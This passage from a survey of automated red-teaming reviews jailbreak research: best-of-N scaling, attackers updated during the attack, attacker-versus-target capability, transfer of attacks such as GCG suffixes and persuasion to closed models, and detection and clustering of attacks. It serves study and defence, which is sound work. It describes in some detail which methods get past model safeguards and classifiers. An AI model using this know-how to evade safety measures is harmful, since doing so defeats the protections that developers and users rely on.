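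In practice, the odds of success probably vary continuously across requests, from easy ones to nearly impossible ones. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) cites two relevant results. Hughes and colleagues found that under best-of-N sampling, which means trying N prompts and counting the best result, success follows a power law in the number of attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues then showed how a power law can arise even though success on each individual request follows the exponential formula above.

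The reason is that hard requests dominate what is left after many tries. Suppose that, for small p, the density of requests with odds p is proportional to p^(b−1) for some constant b. For large k, (1−p)^k is close to e^(−kp) wherever it still matters, so the share of requests that remain unbroken is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^k\big] \;\propto\; \int_0^{\infty} p^{\,b-1} e^{-kp}\,dp \;\propto\; k^{-b}.$$

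In the simplest case, the odds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the unbroken share after k tries is 1/(k+1). Nine tries leave 10% of requests unbroken, and 99 tries leave 1%. When more requests have odds near zero, b is smaller and the unbroken share falls more slowly. Halving it takes four times as many tries at b = 0.5, and sixteen times as many at b = 0.25. The total cost of sampling can therefore be high even when each sample costs little. If some requests have no chance of being broken, the curve eventually flattens, as in the table.

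### Updating the attacker during the attack

An attacker with fixed weights has the same odds on its hundredth independent sample as on its first. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes the weights during the attack. TTT stands for test-time training, which means training a model on the problem it is trying to solve. The method falls between amortization and per-prompt search because it trains an attacker model, but only for one request against one target, and then discards what the model has learned.

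The attacker writes a small batch of prompts, the target answers them, and a judge scores the answers. The algorithm then updates an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the attacker, and the updated attacker writes the next batch. When the attacker reaches the limit of 120 prompts, the algorithm resets the adapter, and the next request starts from the original attacker.

With so few prompts, the attacker has to learn something even from a batch of failures. Red-TTT therefore uses a graded reward that scores a partly compliant answer above a refusal and penalizes prompts that have drifted from the request. It also keeps the best prompts from earlier batches and trains on them again.

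The other main change is to how the scores become training weights. GRPO encourages every prompt that scores clearly above its group's average. But an attack needs only one success, so Red-TTT concentrates on the best prompts. For n prompts with rewards r, the training weight of prompt i is

$$A_i = \frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta r_j}} - \frac{1}{n}.$$

Suppose four prompts score 0, 0, 2 and 3. GRPO gives them weights of about −0.96, −0.96, +0.58 and +1.35, so the last two both become more likely. Red-TTT with β = 3 gives about −0.25, −0.25, −0.20 and +0.70, so even the second-best prompt becomes less likely. With a very small β, the formula behaves much like GRPO. Red-TTT raises β during the attack, so it gradually becomes more selective.

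Hu and colleagues tested three attackers based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The first was the plain model. The second used ReNeLLM, a published method for rewriting requests without training. The third was Jailbreak-R1, which Guo and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning. Each attacker had 120 prompts per HarmBench request, whether or not its weights were updated. The table averages the results over four targets: Llama-3-8B, GPT-oss-20B, GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

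| Attacker | One attempt | 120 attempts, fixed weights | 120 attempts, Red-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 5.5% | 38% | 57% |
| ReNeLLM | 10% | 68% | 81% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 10% | 61% | 79% |

The updates raised the average success rate across all attackers and targets from 55.9% to 72.4%. All 12 pairings improved, by 9 to 23 percentage points. Red-TTT also succeeded on 23% to 69% of the requests on which the fixed attacker had failed. When the plain model attacked Llama-3-8B, the fixed attacker needed about 17 times as many samples to match Red-TTT. Hu and colleagues measured that ratio only for this pairing and don't claim that it holds elsewhere.

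The table is also one of the cleaner tests of ordinary attacker training, because the plain model and Jailbreak-R1 have the same base and budget. Training beforehand raised success from 38% to 61%, slightly more than training during the attack did. The two also work together, since Red-TTT improved Jailbreak-R1 by almost as much as it improved the plain model. But ReNeLLM did better than Jailbreak-R1 on average without any training, so a good hand-designed procedure can work as well as a trained attacker.

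The budget counts only prompts, not the computation for Red-TTT's updates. These run on the attacker's own hardware, and Hu and colleagues describe them as lightweight, but the attacker has to repeat them for every request. The method therefore makes most sense for hard requests, or when access to the target is scarce. Hu and colleagues suggest an extension that carries some of the learning over from one request to the next, which would bring the method closer to amortizing its training across requests.

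The method also seems sensitive to changes in its design. With the plain model attacking Llama-3-8B, Red-TTT had a 66% success rate and the fixed attacker had 49%. Replacing the weighting formula with GRPO's, removing the stored prompts, or dropping the classifier from the reward each lowered Red-TTT's rate to between 46% and 50%. The classifier also helped judge the final results, so the attacker may have learned to exploit the judge. Hu and colleagues had a separate model rescore the plain attacker's results under two other rubrics, and Red-TTT still scored higher.

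### Attackers less capable than their targets

In the same experiments, PAIR and TAP did much worse than independent sampling. With the plain model as the attacker and Llama-3-8B as the target, they reached 15% and 7%, while sampling reached 49%. Both methods rely on the attacker to use its earlier failures to write a better attempt, which a small model may not do well.

Panfilov and colleagues studied how much the attacker's general ability matters. They tested more than 600 pairs, formed from 22 attackers and 29 targets, on 50 HarmBench requests. They prompted each attacker to follow four published methods, including PAIR and TAP. None was trained to attack, and the only fine-tuning was to stop attackers from refusing to take part. Each pair's result is the highest success rate that any of the four methods achieved, with up to 25 attempts per request.

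The measure of ability was MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions in many subjects. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. Success against a target fell slowly as the target's score approached the strongest attacker's score of about 62%, then quickly once the target scored higher.

For a given target t, they modelled this as an S-shaped curve:

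$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha_t + \beta_t\,\delta)}},$$

where δ is the attacker's benchmark score minus the target's, both on a log-odds scale, and the constants α and β depend on the target. The curve fitted to open Qwen2.5 models also predicted the results for closed Gemini and OpenAI models closely. Four early Llama models resisted attacks better than their scores would suggest, so capability isn't the only thing that matters. Panfilov and colleagues think that heavy safety training can keep a model safe from stronger attackers for longer.

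If this pattern continues, a trained attacker will become less effective even if its target gets the same kind of safety training as before. Each new target will be more capable, and retraining the same small model may no longer be enough. Anyone who uses a prompted attacker can switch to a better model when one comes out. The study's own forecast is that human red-teamers will succeed less often as models improve. It treats a human as an attacker with a fixed MMLU-Pro score of about 90%. That seems like a weak proxy, because an exam score is a poor measure of how well someone can mislead a model, and people can also use models to help them.

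The Red-TTT results suggest that training and retries can make up for a good deal of missing capability. With 120 samples, the plain Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, jailbroke DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large model from 2026, on 27% of requests, and Jailbreak-R1 did so on 58.5%. The capability study allowed at most 25 attempts and included no attackers trained for the task, so its curve may underestimate small attackers. It is unclear whether training would help as much against a target with stronger safeguards.

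### Compute on both sides

The target model's developer can also put more compute into adversarial training, which means repeatedly attacking the model and training it on data that includes the attacked examples. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how much more compute an attacker needs as a result.

Most of the targets were classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, for tasks such as detecting spam. Against a classifier, an attack succeeded if it changed a correct answer into a wrong one. The attacks were searches such as GCG, run separately on each example. On the spam task, an attack using about 0.0001% of the target's pretraining compute succeeded 50% of the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

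That is a large benefit for a small cost, but further spending brought less. Let D be the compute spent on adversarial training and A the compute an attacker needs per example to keep a success rate of 2%. On a logarithmic plot, the relationship was close to a straight line with a slope s below 1, which means

$$A \propto D^{\,s}, \qquad s<1.$$

Doubling D therefore raises the attacker's cost by less than a factor of two. For example, if s were 0.5 (an invented value), the developer would have to spend 100 times as much to make each attack 10 times as expensive. The slope was even less favourable to the defender for kinds of attack not used in training.

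Howe and colleagues nevertheless see some hope for defenders. When adversarial training used the same fraction of pretraining compute, it increased the compute needed for an attack more for larger models than for smaller ones. If that trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more compute than defending it. This prediction extrapolates well beyond the sizes they tested, and their results on models that write answers were much more limited.

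In this comparison, the developer also runs adversarial training only once, and it protects against every later attack, while the attacker runs a new search for each example. An attacker who trains a model can likewise spread the training compute over many attacks. Nobody in the study trained an attacker model, so the measured slopes don't apply to that case, and the balance might shift further towards attackers. But one round of adversarial training might make the attacker model obsolete, and its owner would then have to spend C_train again.

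### The case for using a general model instead

Training a specialized attacker made sense when general models were poor at jailbreaking. General models have since become much better at open-ended technical work, and two projects from 2026 suggest that a strong one can now search for attacks well on its own.

*Claudini* (2026) uses an agent based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to research attack algorithms. The agent starts from existing code for methods such as GCG and repeatedly revises it to produce new algorithms, rather than writing jailbreaks directly. The new algorithms outperformed all of the more than 30 existing methods in the comparison. *Claudini* presents white-box attacks as especially suitable for this kind of automation, which is plausible because the loss gives the agent a precise score for each change.

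A better search algorithm lowers C_opt, which weakens the case for training an attacker. In the invented example, halving C_opt raises the break-even point from about 202 requests to 408. But a better algorithm also lowers the cost of training data for attackers that imitate the search. For an attacker like AmpleGCG, where searches account for much of the training cost, the two effects largely cancel. The agent's work is also amortized, since anyone can reuse the finished algorithm, but they still have to run it on every request.

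Anthropic's Anvil is closer to a direct replacement for a trained attacker. In February 2026, the company set a goal of building a system that could find jailbreaks as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. The bounty pays outsiders to report weaknesses in the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists the goal as completed on October 6.

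Later that month, Anthropic (2026) reported the main result in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. The system attempted the same eight questions as the human participants, against three generations of classifiers. It beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier generation and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

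Anthropic published a fuller account in November under the name Anvil. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 summarized it in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). Anvil runs many independent Claude sessions in parallel. Researchers can supply some initial strategies, and each session adapts its approach to the target's replies. 智东西 attributes the results mainly to Claude's reasoning and skill as an agent, and describes no training of the attacker's weights.

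In a test of whether models would carry out cyberattacks in a simulated environment, Anvil succeeded on all 24 combinations of task and model, and each first success took between half an hour and three and a half hours. Outside experts attempted 22 of the combinations and reported 11 successes, but nine of those relied on a helper model with weaker safeguards or none. In a test of whether a model would reveal its hidden reasoning, Anvil found the first substantial leak after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200.

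Anvil also let Anthropic measure a safeguard's strength by how many messages or requests an attack needs. In the cyber tests, turning on the safeguards raised the number of messages needed by as much as 28 times. Successive versions of the classifier against reasoning leaks roughly tripled the number of requests Anvil needed. This measure is arguably more useful to a developer than a success rate, which always depends on how many attempts the attacker had.

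Training attackers may still be useful, because Anvil's advantage came partly from its tools. At a similar budget, Anvil completed 118 of 124 cyber tasks, while Anthropic's previous system completed 75. The older system lacked tools for probing the classifier's scores and for exploring complex strategies. Outsiders wouldn't normally see those scores, so they would probably take longer to succeed than Anvil did.

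Anvil also didn't find everything that people did. Anthropic sampled attacks from both and had Claude group them into 54 strategies. Both found 30 of these, only people found 18, and only Anvil found six. Anvil's own strategies scored higher on average, but a developer who relied only on Anvil would have missed a third of the 54.

Anvil also amortizes some of its work without changing any weights. Anthropic built a library of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. Starting from the library cut the time for an evaluation from about a day to three hours, and the safeguards still ranked in the same order. The savings resemble those from a trained attacker, and the library is probably easier to update when the target changes.

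Anthropic also had access that most outsiders lack, because it could run the Claude model behind Anvil without the usual safeguards. The success rate rose with the strength of that model, as Panfilov and colleagues' results would predict. When Anthropic turned the safeguards on for the attacker, they blocked up to 97% of sessions, 85% of them at the first request. Most outsiders would therefore have to use an open model, which may be less capable, or first find a way around those safeguards. A small attacker trained for the purpose doesn't face this obstacle, and each sample from it is likely to cost far less than a message from a frontier agent.

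Anvil's published results are in hours and requests, not money or computation, so they can't be put into the break-even formula. They also compare Anvil with people and an older automated system, not with a trained attacker. Settling the question requires comparing trained attackers directly with strong prompted models, as in the comparison of GPT-Red with a prompted GPT-5.5 described later. For now, a general model looks like the better choice for a developer who has an unrestricted one and needs to find a modest number of serious weaknesses quickly. Training an attacker still has a clear advantage when the same target must face a very large number of attacks, as in adversarial training.

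## Whether attacks carry over to closed models

A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private and sells access through an app or an API. An attacker usually has only black-box access to it, has to pay for every query, and may lose the account. Researchers developed most of the attackers described so far on small open models, so it matters whether the attacks also work on closed ones.

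### Three claims about transfer

An attack can carry over to a closed model in several senses. In the strictest sense, the attacker uses open models to find a prompt string, then sends it to the closed model unchanged. Developing the string takes no queries to the closed model, and using it takes one query per request.

A weaker claim is that a generator trained on open models can find a prompt that works on a closed model if the attacker samples many prompts for each request and tries them until one succeeds. No single prompt has to transfer well, but the attacker needs tens or hundreds of queries per request and some way to recognize a success from the text of the reply.

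Other attackers tune the generator on the closed model's replies. They develop the attack against the same model they test it on, so this isn't strictly transfer. The method needs only text access, but it requires queries during training as well as afterwards.

### Prompts and generators developed on open models

The best-known early result involves fixed prompts. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) reports that GCG prompts made on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco succeeded more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 1, and more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5.

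Liao and Sun got much lower rates with a single GCG suffix made on the same two families. They also trained a version of AmpleGCG on suffixes from those models and tested it on 50 AdvBench requests. The targets were the June 2023 (0613) and January 2024 (0125) versions of GPT-3.5 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

| Attack | Prompts per request | GPT-3.5-0613 | GPT-3.5-0125 | GPT-4-0613 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
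| One universal GCG suffix | 1 | 6% | 12% | 0% |
| Many universal GCG suffixes | 140 | 28% | 56% | 2% |
| AmpleGCG | 200 | 74% | 92% | 6% |
| AmpleGCG | 400 | 80% | 98% | 12% |

Liao and Sun judged success more strictly, which may explain part of the gap with the early result. They used a list of refusal phrases, two classifiers and GPT-4, then checked the successes by hand. In their experiment, most of the success on GPT-3.5 came from sending many prompts. The generator also did better than a large collection of GCG suffixes, although it had somewhat more attempts.

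Some requests were probably much harder than others. Doubling the samples cut the share of unbroken requests on the older GPT-3.5 only from 26% to 20%. The share would have fallen to about 7% if all requests had been equally hard and the samples independent. On GPT-4, doubling the samples raised the number of broken requests from three to six, too few to show a trend.

Paulus and colleagues ran a similar test with far fewer attempts. They trained AdvPrompter against Vicuna-13B and sent its suffixes to GPT-3.5-0301 and GPT-4-0613, with one or ten attempts at each of 104 requests. AdvPrompter beat the universal suffixes from GCG and AutoDAN on both models with a single attempt, and its lead grew with ten. Llama-2, an open model, was the hardest target in the transfer test, so closed models aren't necessarily harder to break than open ones.

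All of these targets are from 2023 or early 2024, and the rates are of historical interest only.

### Generators tuned on the closed model's replies

Basani and Zhang adapted GASP to each of seven closed models separately, using the model's text replies. GASP also queries the target model after training to rank candidate suffixes for a new request. The table shows success with ten attempts per request and the API fees for each attack.

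| Target | Success at 10 attempts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 41% | $0.52 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | $0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 47% | $2.31 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 32% | $0.39 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 57% | $0.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40% | $2.69 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59% | $4.41 |

The attacks on the three GPT models took between 1,664 and 2,376 API requests each. These requests are cheap, but that many from one customer is a lot of suspicious traffic. AmpleGCG can need many more queries in total. Basani and Zhang report that on the open model Llama-3-8B, AmpleGCG succeeded on 84% of requests after 74,000 queries, while GASP reached 68% after 2,500.

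These results show that a small generator can learn to attack a closed model using only the text that model returns, but they don't show that an attack developed on another model would have worked. GASP's 47% on GPT-4o can't be compared with AmpleGCG's 12% on GPT-4 because the target models, requests and numbers of attempts were all different.

For attackers trained by reinforcement learning, success on a closed model is also evidence of transfer only if the reward came from a different model. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained to find prompts that produce a specified behaviour, which reached 100% success on AdvBench. The reward was how likely the target model was to produce that behaviour. Many closed services return only text, so an attacker would have to compute this reward on an open model and rely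 on transfer, or use a judge's score instead. Transluce, a research organization whose staff overlap with that team, followed with its own investigator agents trained by reinforcement learning in September 2025. GPT-Red, a trained attacker described in a later section, did carry over from one defender to another and to a live agent.

### Why an attack might carry over

One explanation for why attacks carry over is that models represent text in similar ways, so a prompt that exploits a flaw in one model's representations can exploit the same flaw in another's. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this on 20 open models from three families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 published jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which produced 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten replies to each prompt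 from every model. A prompt's strength on a model is the judge's average score over the ten replies.

To measure how similar two models are, they used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that a model represents most similarly. If G is the set of all these pairs of neighbours, then the similarity of models A and B is

$$m(A,B) = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}.$$

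Two models that share 50 of every 100 neighbours score 50/150, or about 0.33. The measure uses harmless prompts so that the score doesn't simply reflect both models refusing the same things.

Angell and colleagues then asked how well a prompt's strength on one model predicts whether it will work on another. Strength was a good predictor for every pair of very similar models and for some dissimilar pairs, so similarity seems to be enough for transfer but not necessary. The relationship between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. However, Angell and colleagues chose the layer used to compare models because it predicted transfer best, which may make the relationship look somewhat stronger than it is.

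This correlation could have other causes, because models from one family share training data and safety methods as well as similar representations. Angell and colleagues therefore changed the similarity directly. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model to imitate the other's answers to harmless requests. In the pair that changed most, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning the two models agreed on about 59 of every 100 neighbours instead of 44.

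Transfer improved in all three pairs. For the existing jailbreaks, neither the prompts nor the target had changed, so the improvement means that a prompt's success on the imitator had become a better predictor of its success on the target. New suffixes optimized on the imitator also transferred better than those optimized on the original model. This is the strongest evidence for the explanation, though every target in the experiment was an open model.

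In Xiao and colleagues' image experiments, copies of a classifier were poor substitutes for it until repeatedly retrained on adversarial images, whereas here harmless answers were enough to help. The same effect may have occurred by accident with Vicuna, which was trained on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. That could be one reason why suffixes made on Vicuna worked so well on GPT-3.5.

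Similar safety data may also explain transfer, since two developers who train their models to refuse much the same examples may leave the same gaps. There is less direct evidence for this explanation. The imitation experiment suggests that shared safety data isn't necessary, because transfer improved even though the imitators never saw the target's answers to harmful requests. But the experiment doesn't rule out shared data as a further cause, particularly within a model family.

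Whether an attack transfers may also depend on what kind of attack it is. A readable prompt that offers a plausible reason for a request relies on something most chat models have learned to do, which is to take the user's stated purpose into account. A gibberish suffix may depend on how one model processes particular tokens. AdvPrompter's lead over GCG on closed models fits this idea. So does *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026), in which four reasoning models with instructions but no special training tried to persuade nine widely used models over several turns. The paper concludes that persuasion by such models makes jailbreaking cheap and accessible to non-experts. However, AmpleGCG's gibberish suffixes broke GPT-3.5 on nearly every request, so an attack doesn't have to be readable to transfer.

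### Why it often doesn't

Other researchers have found that transfer is unreliable. Angell and colleagues cite *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, a 2024 paper by Meade, Patel and Reddy, which found that optimized triggers (strings such as GCG's suffixes) often fail on other models. Failures are most common on models trained with human or automated preferences between answers, which is how developers do much of their safety training. Angell and colleagues also cite 2024 work in which researchers failed to find image jailbreaks that transferred between models that read both images and text.

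Lin and colleagues attribute failures to transfer to a suffix's dependence on the model it was optimized on. This resembles overfitting. A search that runs for hundreds of steps against one model can lower the loss by exploiting details that no other model shares. The prompt-injection suffixes made on Qwen3-4B, which mostly failed outside the Qwen family, may be an example.

The successes and failures are compatible if transfer depends on both the strength of the attack and the similarity of the models. A weak suffix will fail on a different model, and even a strong one may fail if the models differ enough. An attacker can't measure a closed model's internal representations, so they can't use this theory directly to predict whether an attack will transfer. A generator that writes many varied prompts avoids some of this uncertainty, because only one of them has to work.

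### What surrounds a closed model

A closed service usually includes more than a model. An input classifier can block a prompt before the model sees it, and an output classifier can stop a harmful reply before the user does. Let a be the chance that the model complies with a prompt, and let u and v be the chances that the prompt gets past the input classifier and that the harmful reply then gets past the output classifier. The success rate on the whole service is

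$$\text{ASR}_{\text{service}} = u\,a\,v,$$

provided that a is measured on prompts that pass the input classifier. With invented values of 10% for a and 20% for each of the others, the rate is 0.4%. An attack that transfers perfectly to the model may therefore still be nearly useless against the service. Attackers trained on an open model without classifiers also have no reason to learn to avoid them.

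Tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, summarized by the security vendor Penligent, show how much safeguards can lower an attack's score. With blocking disabled, one automated jailbreak scored 83% on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. In OpenAI's test, the same attack scored 10% before additional mitigations and 0% after them, though Penligent points out that the zero applies only to that attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, found universal jailbreaks, which work across many cyber requests, in every round of testing up to the launch, but it had much more access than an ordinary user.

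Limits on use matter most to attackers that need many queries. A rate limit slows them down, and an account ban can stop them before they succeed. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability r. The chance of succeeding before the ban is

$$\frac{p}{p + r(1-p)}.$$

If p is 1%, an attacker who could try forever would eventually succeed. With r also at 1%, the chance of success falls to about 50%, and with r at 10%, to about 9%. The attacker can start again with a new account, so bans make an attack harder but not impossible. Bans hinder sending 400 AmpleGCG suffixes, or tuning GASP over some 2,000 requests, more than they hinder sending one prompt that already works.

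Developers can also change the service without notice, which can break a working attack and makes published results hard to repeat unless the dated model version is reported. Updates don't always favour the defender, since AmpleGCG worked better against the 2024 version of GPT-3.5 than the 2023 one.

Closed systems also differ greatly from one another. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK institute's testing, Davies (2025) reported that the institute's team had broken every system it tried. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took around five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Scores on capability benchmarks explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, and Davies credits the gains in resistance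 to deliberate engineering. This fits poorly with a simple rule that more capable targets are harder to break, although the institute's attackers were human experts, not language models.

### Recent closed models under automated search

More recently, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The attackers were open models that no longer refuse requests. They followed published methods and had not been trained to attack. The first version, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*, came out in June 2026 and covered two targets with three judges. Franco later added Fable 5.1 and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

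| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, a branching search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAIR, repeated refinement | 7.7% | 4.7% | – |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises, such as encodings | 0.17% | 0.04% | – |

The PAIR tests covered only some of the categories. Fixed disguises almost never worked in about 47,000 attempts on each of two models, which suggests that developers have largely blocked this well-known kind of attack. Persuasion still worked, but it was about 18 times as successful on Fable 5.1 as on its immediate predecessor, Fable 5. Readable persuasion therefore doesn't carry over reliably, even between successive models from one developer.

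Franco used a newer attacker for Fable 5.1, which may explain some of that change. It can't easily explain all of it, because TAP's success on child-safety requests fell by almost half between the two models, and a stronger attacker should have raised it.

The models also had different weak points. Opus 4.8 failed on 27% of attempts involving phishing or ransomware, while the two Fable models almost never did. Fable 5.1 failed on 46% of attempts involving psychological manipulation, and Fable 5 did worst of the three on misinformation. Since Anthropic presumably reuses much of its safety data, this is some evidence against the idea that models trained on similar data have the same gaps. The attackers wrote new prompts for each target, so this doesn't directly test transfer.

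Part of Fable 5's advantage came from empty replies, which are failures for an attacker whatever their cause. It returned a non-empty reply to 56% of the prompts in the TAP and persuasion tests, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Among the prompts that got a reply, TAP succeeded at similar rates on all three models, between 9.7% and 12.1%. Franco concludes that search attacks succeeded less often on Fable 5 largely because it refused more often. But each model answered a different set of prompts, and those that Fable 5 left unanswered may have been the most dangerous.

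The results also depended on the judges. One judge model confirmed 20% of the suspected successes and another confirmed 66.5%. Fable 5 was the most resistant model regardless of how many judges had to confirm a success. Opus 4.8 looked less resistant than Fable 5.1 when only one or two judges had to confirm it, and more resistant when three or more did.

These rates could be too low for a real service, because the judges saw only attempts that an automatic scorer had flagged and could not recover successes that the scorer missed. They could also be too high, since Franco did not model the filters and monitoring that a deployed product may add.

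The results also don't show what a trained attacker could do. Just over half of TAP's apparent successes on the two Fable models came at the first step of the search, before the attacker had refined anything. Training improves these first attempts, so it might raise the success rates considerably.

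## What a defender can learn from an attacker's outputs

Besides counting how many attacks succeed, a developer can use an attacker model's prompts to build a detector, find and patch the target's weaknesses, and estimate how often the target will fail in use. Each of these uses assumes that the prompts resemble other inputs, such as later attacks or ordinary traffic, and goes wrong when they don't.

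### Detecting generated attacks

The simplest detector measures perplexity. For a prompt s of n tokens, scored by an ordinary language model p₀, this is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(s) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_0(s_t \mid s_{<t})\Big).$$

The filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. A long, readable request can lower the average enough to hide a short gibberish suffix, so *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* also tests a windowed version, which scores the prompt in pieces and blocks it if any piece exceeds the threshold.

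The PAIR experiments showed that perplexity filters stop GCG's gibberish far better than they stop ordinary prose. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports the same pattern for prompt injections. A filter worked extremely well against an attack that writes unreadable tokens but poorly against one that writes readable text. Basani and Zhang scored GASP's suffixes with several language models, and all of them gave low perplexity, so changing the scoring model wouldn't help the filter much.

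Even some search attacks are hard to detect by perplexity. When Howe and colleagues ran an attack called BEAST on 21 examples, it raised the average perplexity of only nine and the maximum of only two. The examples also varied so much in perplexity that any threshold would have either missed many attacks or blocked many harmless prompts.

A trained classifier can use other clues. Suppose a developer trains one on equal numbers of prompts from an attacker q and from ordinary traffic r. The ideal classifier gives prompt s the score

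$$D(s) = \frac{q(s)}{q(s)+r(s)}.$$

This score is high for any prompt that the attacker writes more often than ordinary users do, even if the prompt is fluent. But it measures how closely a prompt resembles the attacker's output, not how dangerous the prompt is, so it can be high for a harmless prompt in the attacker's style and low for a jailbreak that this attacker would hardly ever write.

Detectors get worse on unfamiliar attacks. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) trained small classifiers, called probes, on the target's internal representation of a prompt. The probes predicted whether a jailbreak would succeed with over 80% accuracy for attack types seen in training, but that accuracy did not carry over to unseen types. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) trained a detector on one month of labelled data, and it got worse over the next nine months. Because the change was slow,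 the paper proposes regularly retraining the detector on its own labels, which avoids paying people to label new prompts. This probably works best for gradual changes, because retraining won't correct a detector that confidently labels a new attack as harmless.

When attacks are rare, even a small false positive rate can make most of a detector's flags wrong. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts. In a million prompts, it catches 95 of the 100 attacks and flags about 10,000 harmless prompts, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct.

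Defenders can first run a detector that needs little compute, then a better one on whatever it flags. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a system in which a probe on the model's internal activations screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which reads both sides of the conversation. The system adds about 1% to computing costs. Anthropic reported a lower rate of successful attacks than with any approach it had tested before, and nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the system.

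### Sorting attacks into tactics

A developer who wants to fix the target needs to know which kinds of attack work. The usual way to find out is to embed the successful prompts and cluster them. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* describes a system from Capital One that learns which combinations of published requests and published tactics are most likely to succeed. The researchers clustered its successful attacks on Llama-3-70B into 14 subjects and nine families of tactics. Fiction, role-play, obfuscation and false claims of legitimacy accounted for most of the successes.

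This gives a developer a list of things to fix, but the list can only include tactics from the system's source material. Some of the weaknesses may be common to many models, since a system trained against one model worked against another without retraining. To find weaknesses specific to one target, a developer would have to compare attacks across several targets, or train an attacker against that target, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red.

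The size of a cluster can also mislead. If an attacker uses tactic k in a share $\pi_k$ of its attempts, and the tactic succeeds with probability $a_k$, then the tactic's share of all successes is

$$\frac{\pi_k a_k}{\sum_j \pi_j a_j}.$$

The earlier attacker has two tactics, which succeed 60% and 50% of the time. If it uses the first in 90% of its attempts, that tactic produces almost 11 times as many successes as the second, although the target is nearly as weak against both. Mode collapse makes this distortion worse, because a tactic the attacker has dropped produces no successes.

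Human attackers also favour some tactics over others. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorted the dialogues from a red-teaming contest into seven families of jailbreak. Impersonation and fictional scenarios appeared in 51% of the dialogues, but every family's success rate was between 9.4% and 17.2%. A developer would therefore learn more from each tactic's success rate than from its number of successes, provided the attacker has tried each tactic often enough.

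Clustering also has the problem noted earlier with embeddings, which reflect subject matter more than tactics. PIAtlas, which Damianakis and Psounis introduced in *SoK* (2026), instead sorts prompt injections by how the text is constructed. Its six classes are manipulating instructions, faking the text's source, obfuscation, social engineering, inventing a scenario, and dictating the form of the answer. One attack can belong to several classes.

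Damianakis and Psounis clustered 4,663 attack templates without using these labels, then measured how well the clusters matched them on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Clusters based on an ordinary embedding scored 0.36, and the score rose to 0.51 when they instructed the same embedding model to represent how each template was constructed instead of its content. Even then, the clusters partly followed each benchmark's wording. Two templates that used the same techniques but came from different benchmarks shared a cluster only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for random pairs. A developer who pools prompts from two attackers could easily mistake a difference in the attackers' writing styles for two separate weaknesses.

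### Whether new attacks recombine old ones

Many jailbreaks combine several techniques. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls these techniques primitives and builds its test attacks by combining them. Some primitives carry the harmful request, while others change its form, for example by encoding it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) instead assigns each attack to whichever of 17 mechanisms is dominant. This makes it easier to count the mechanisms a test covers, but it hides which ones an attack combines.

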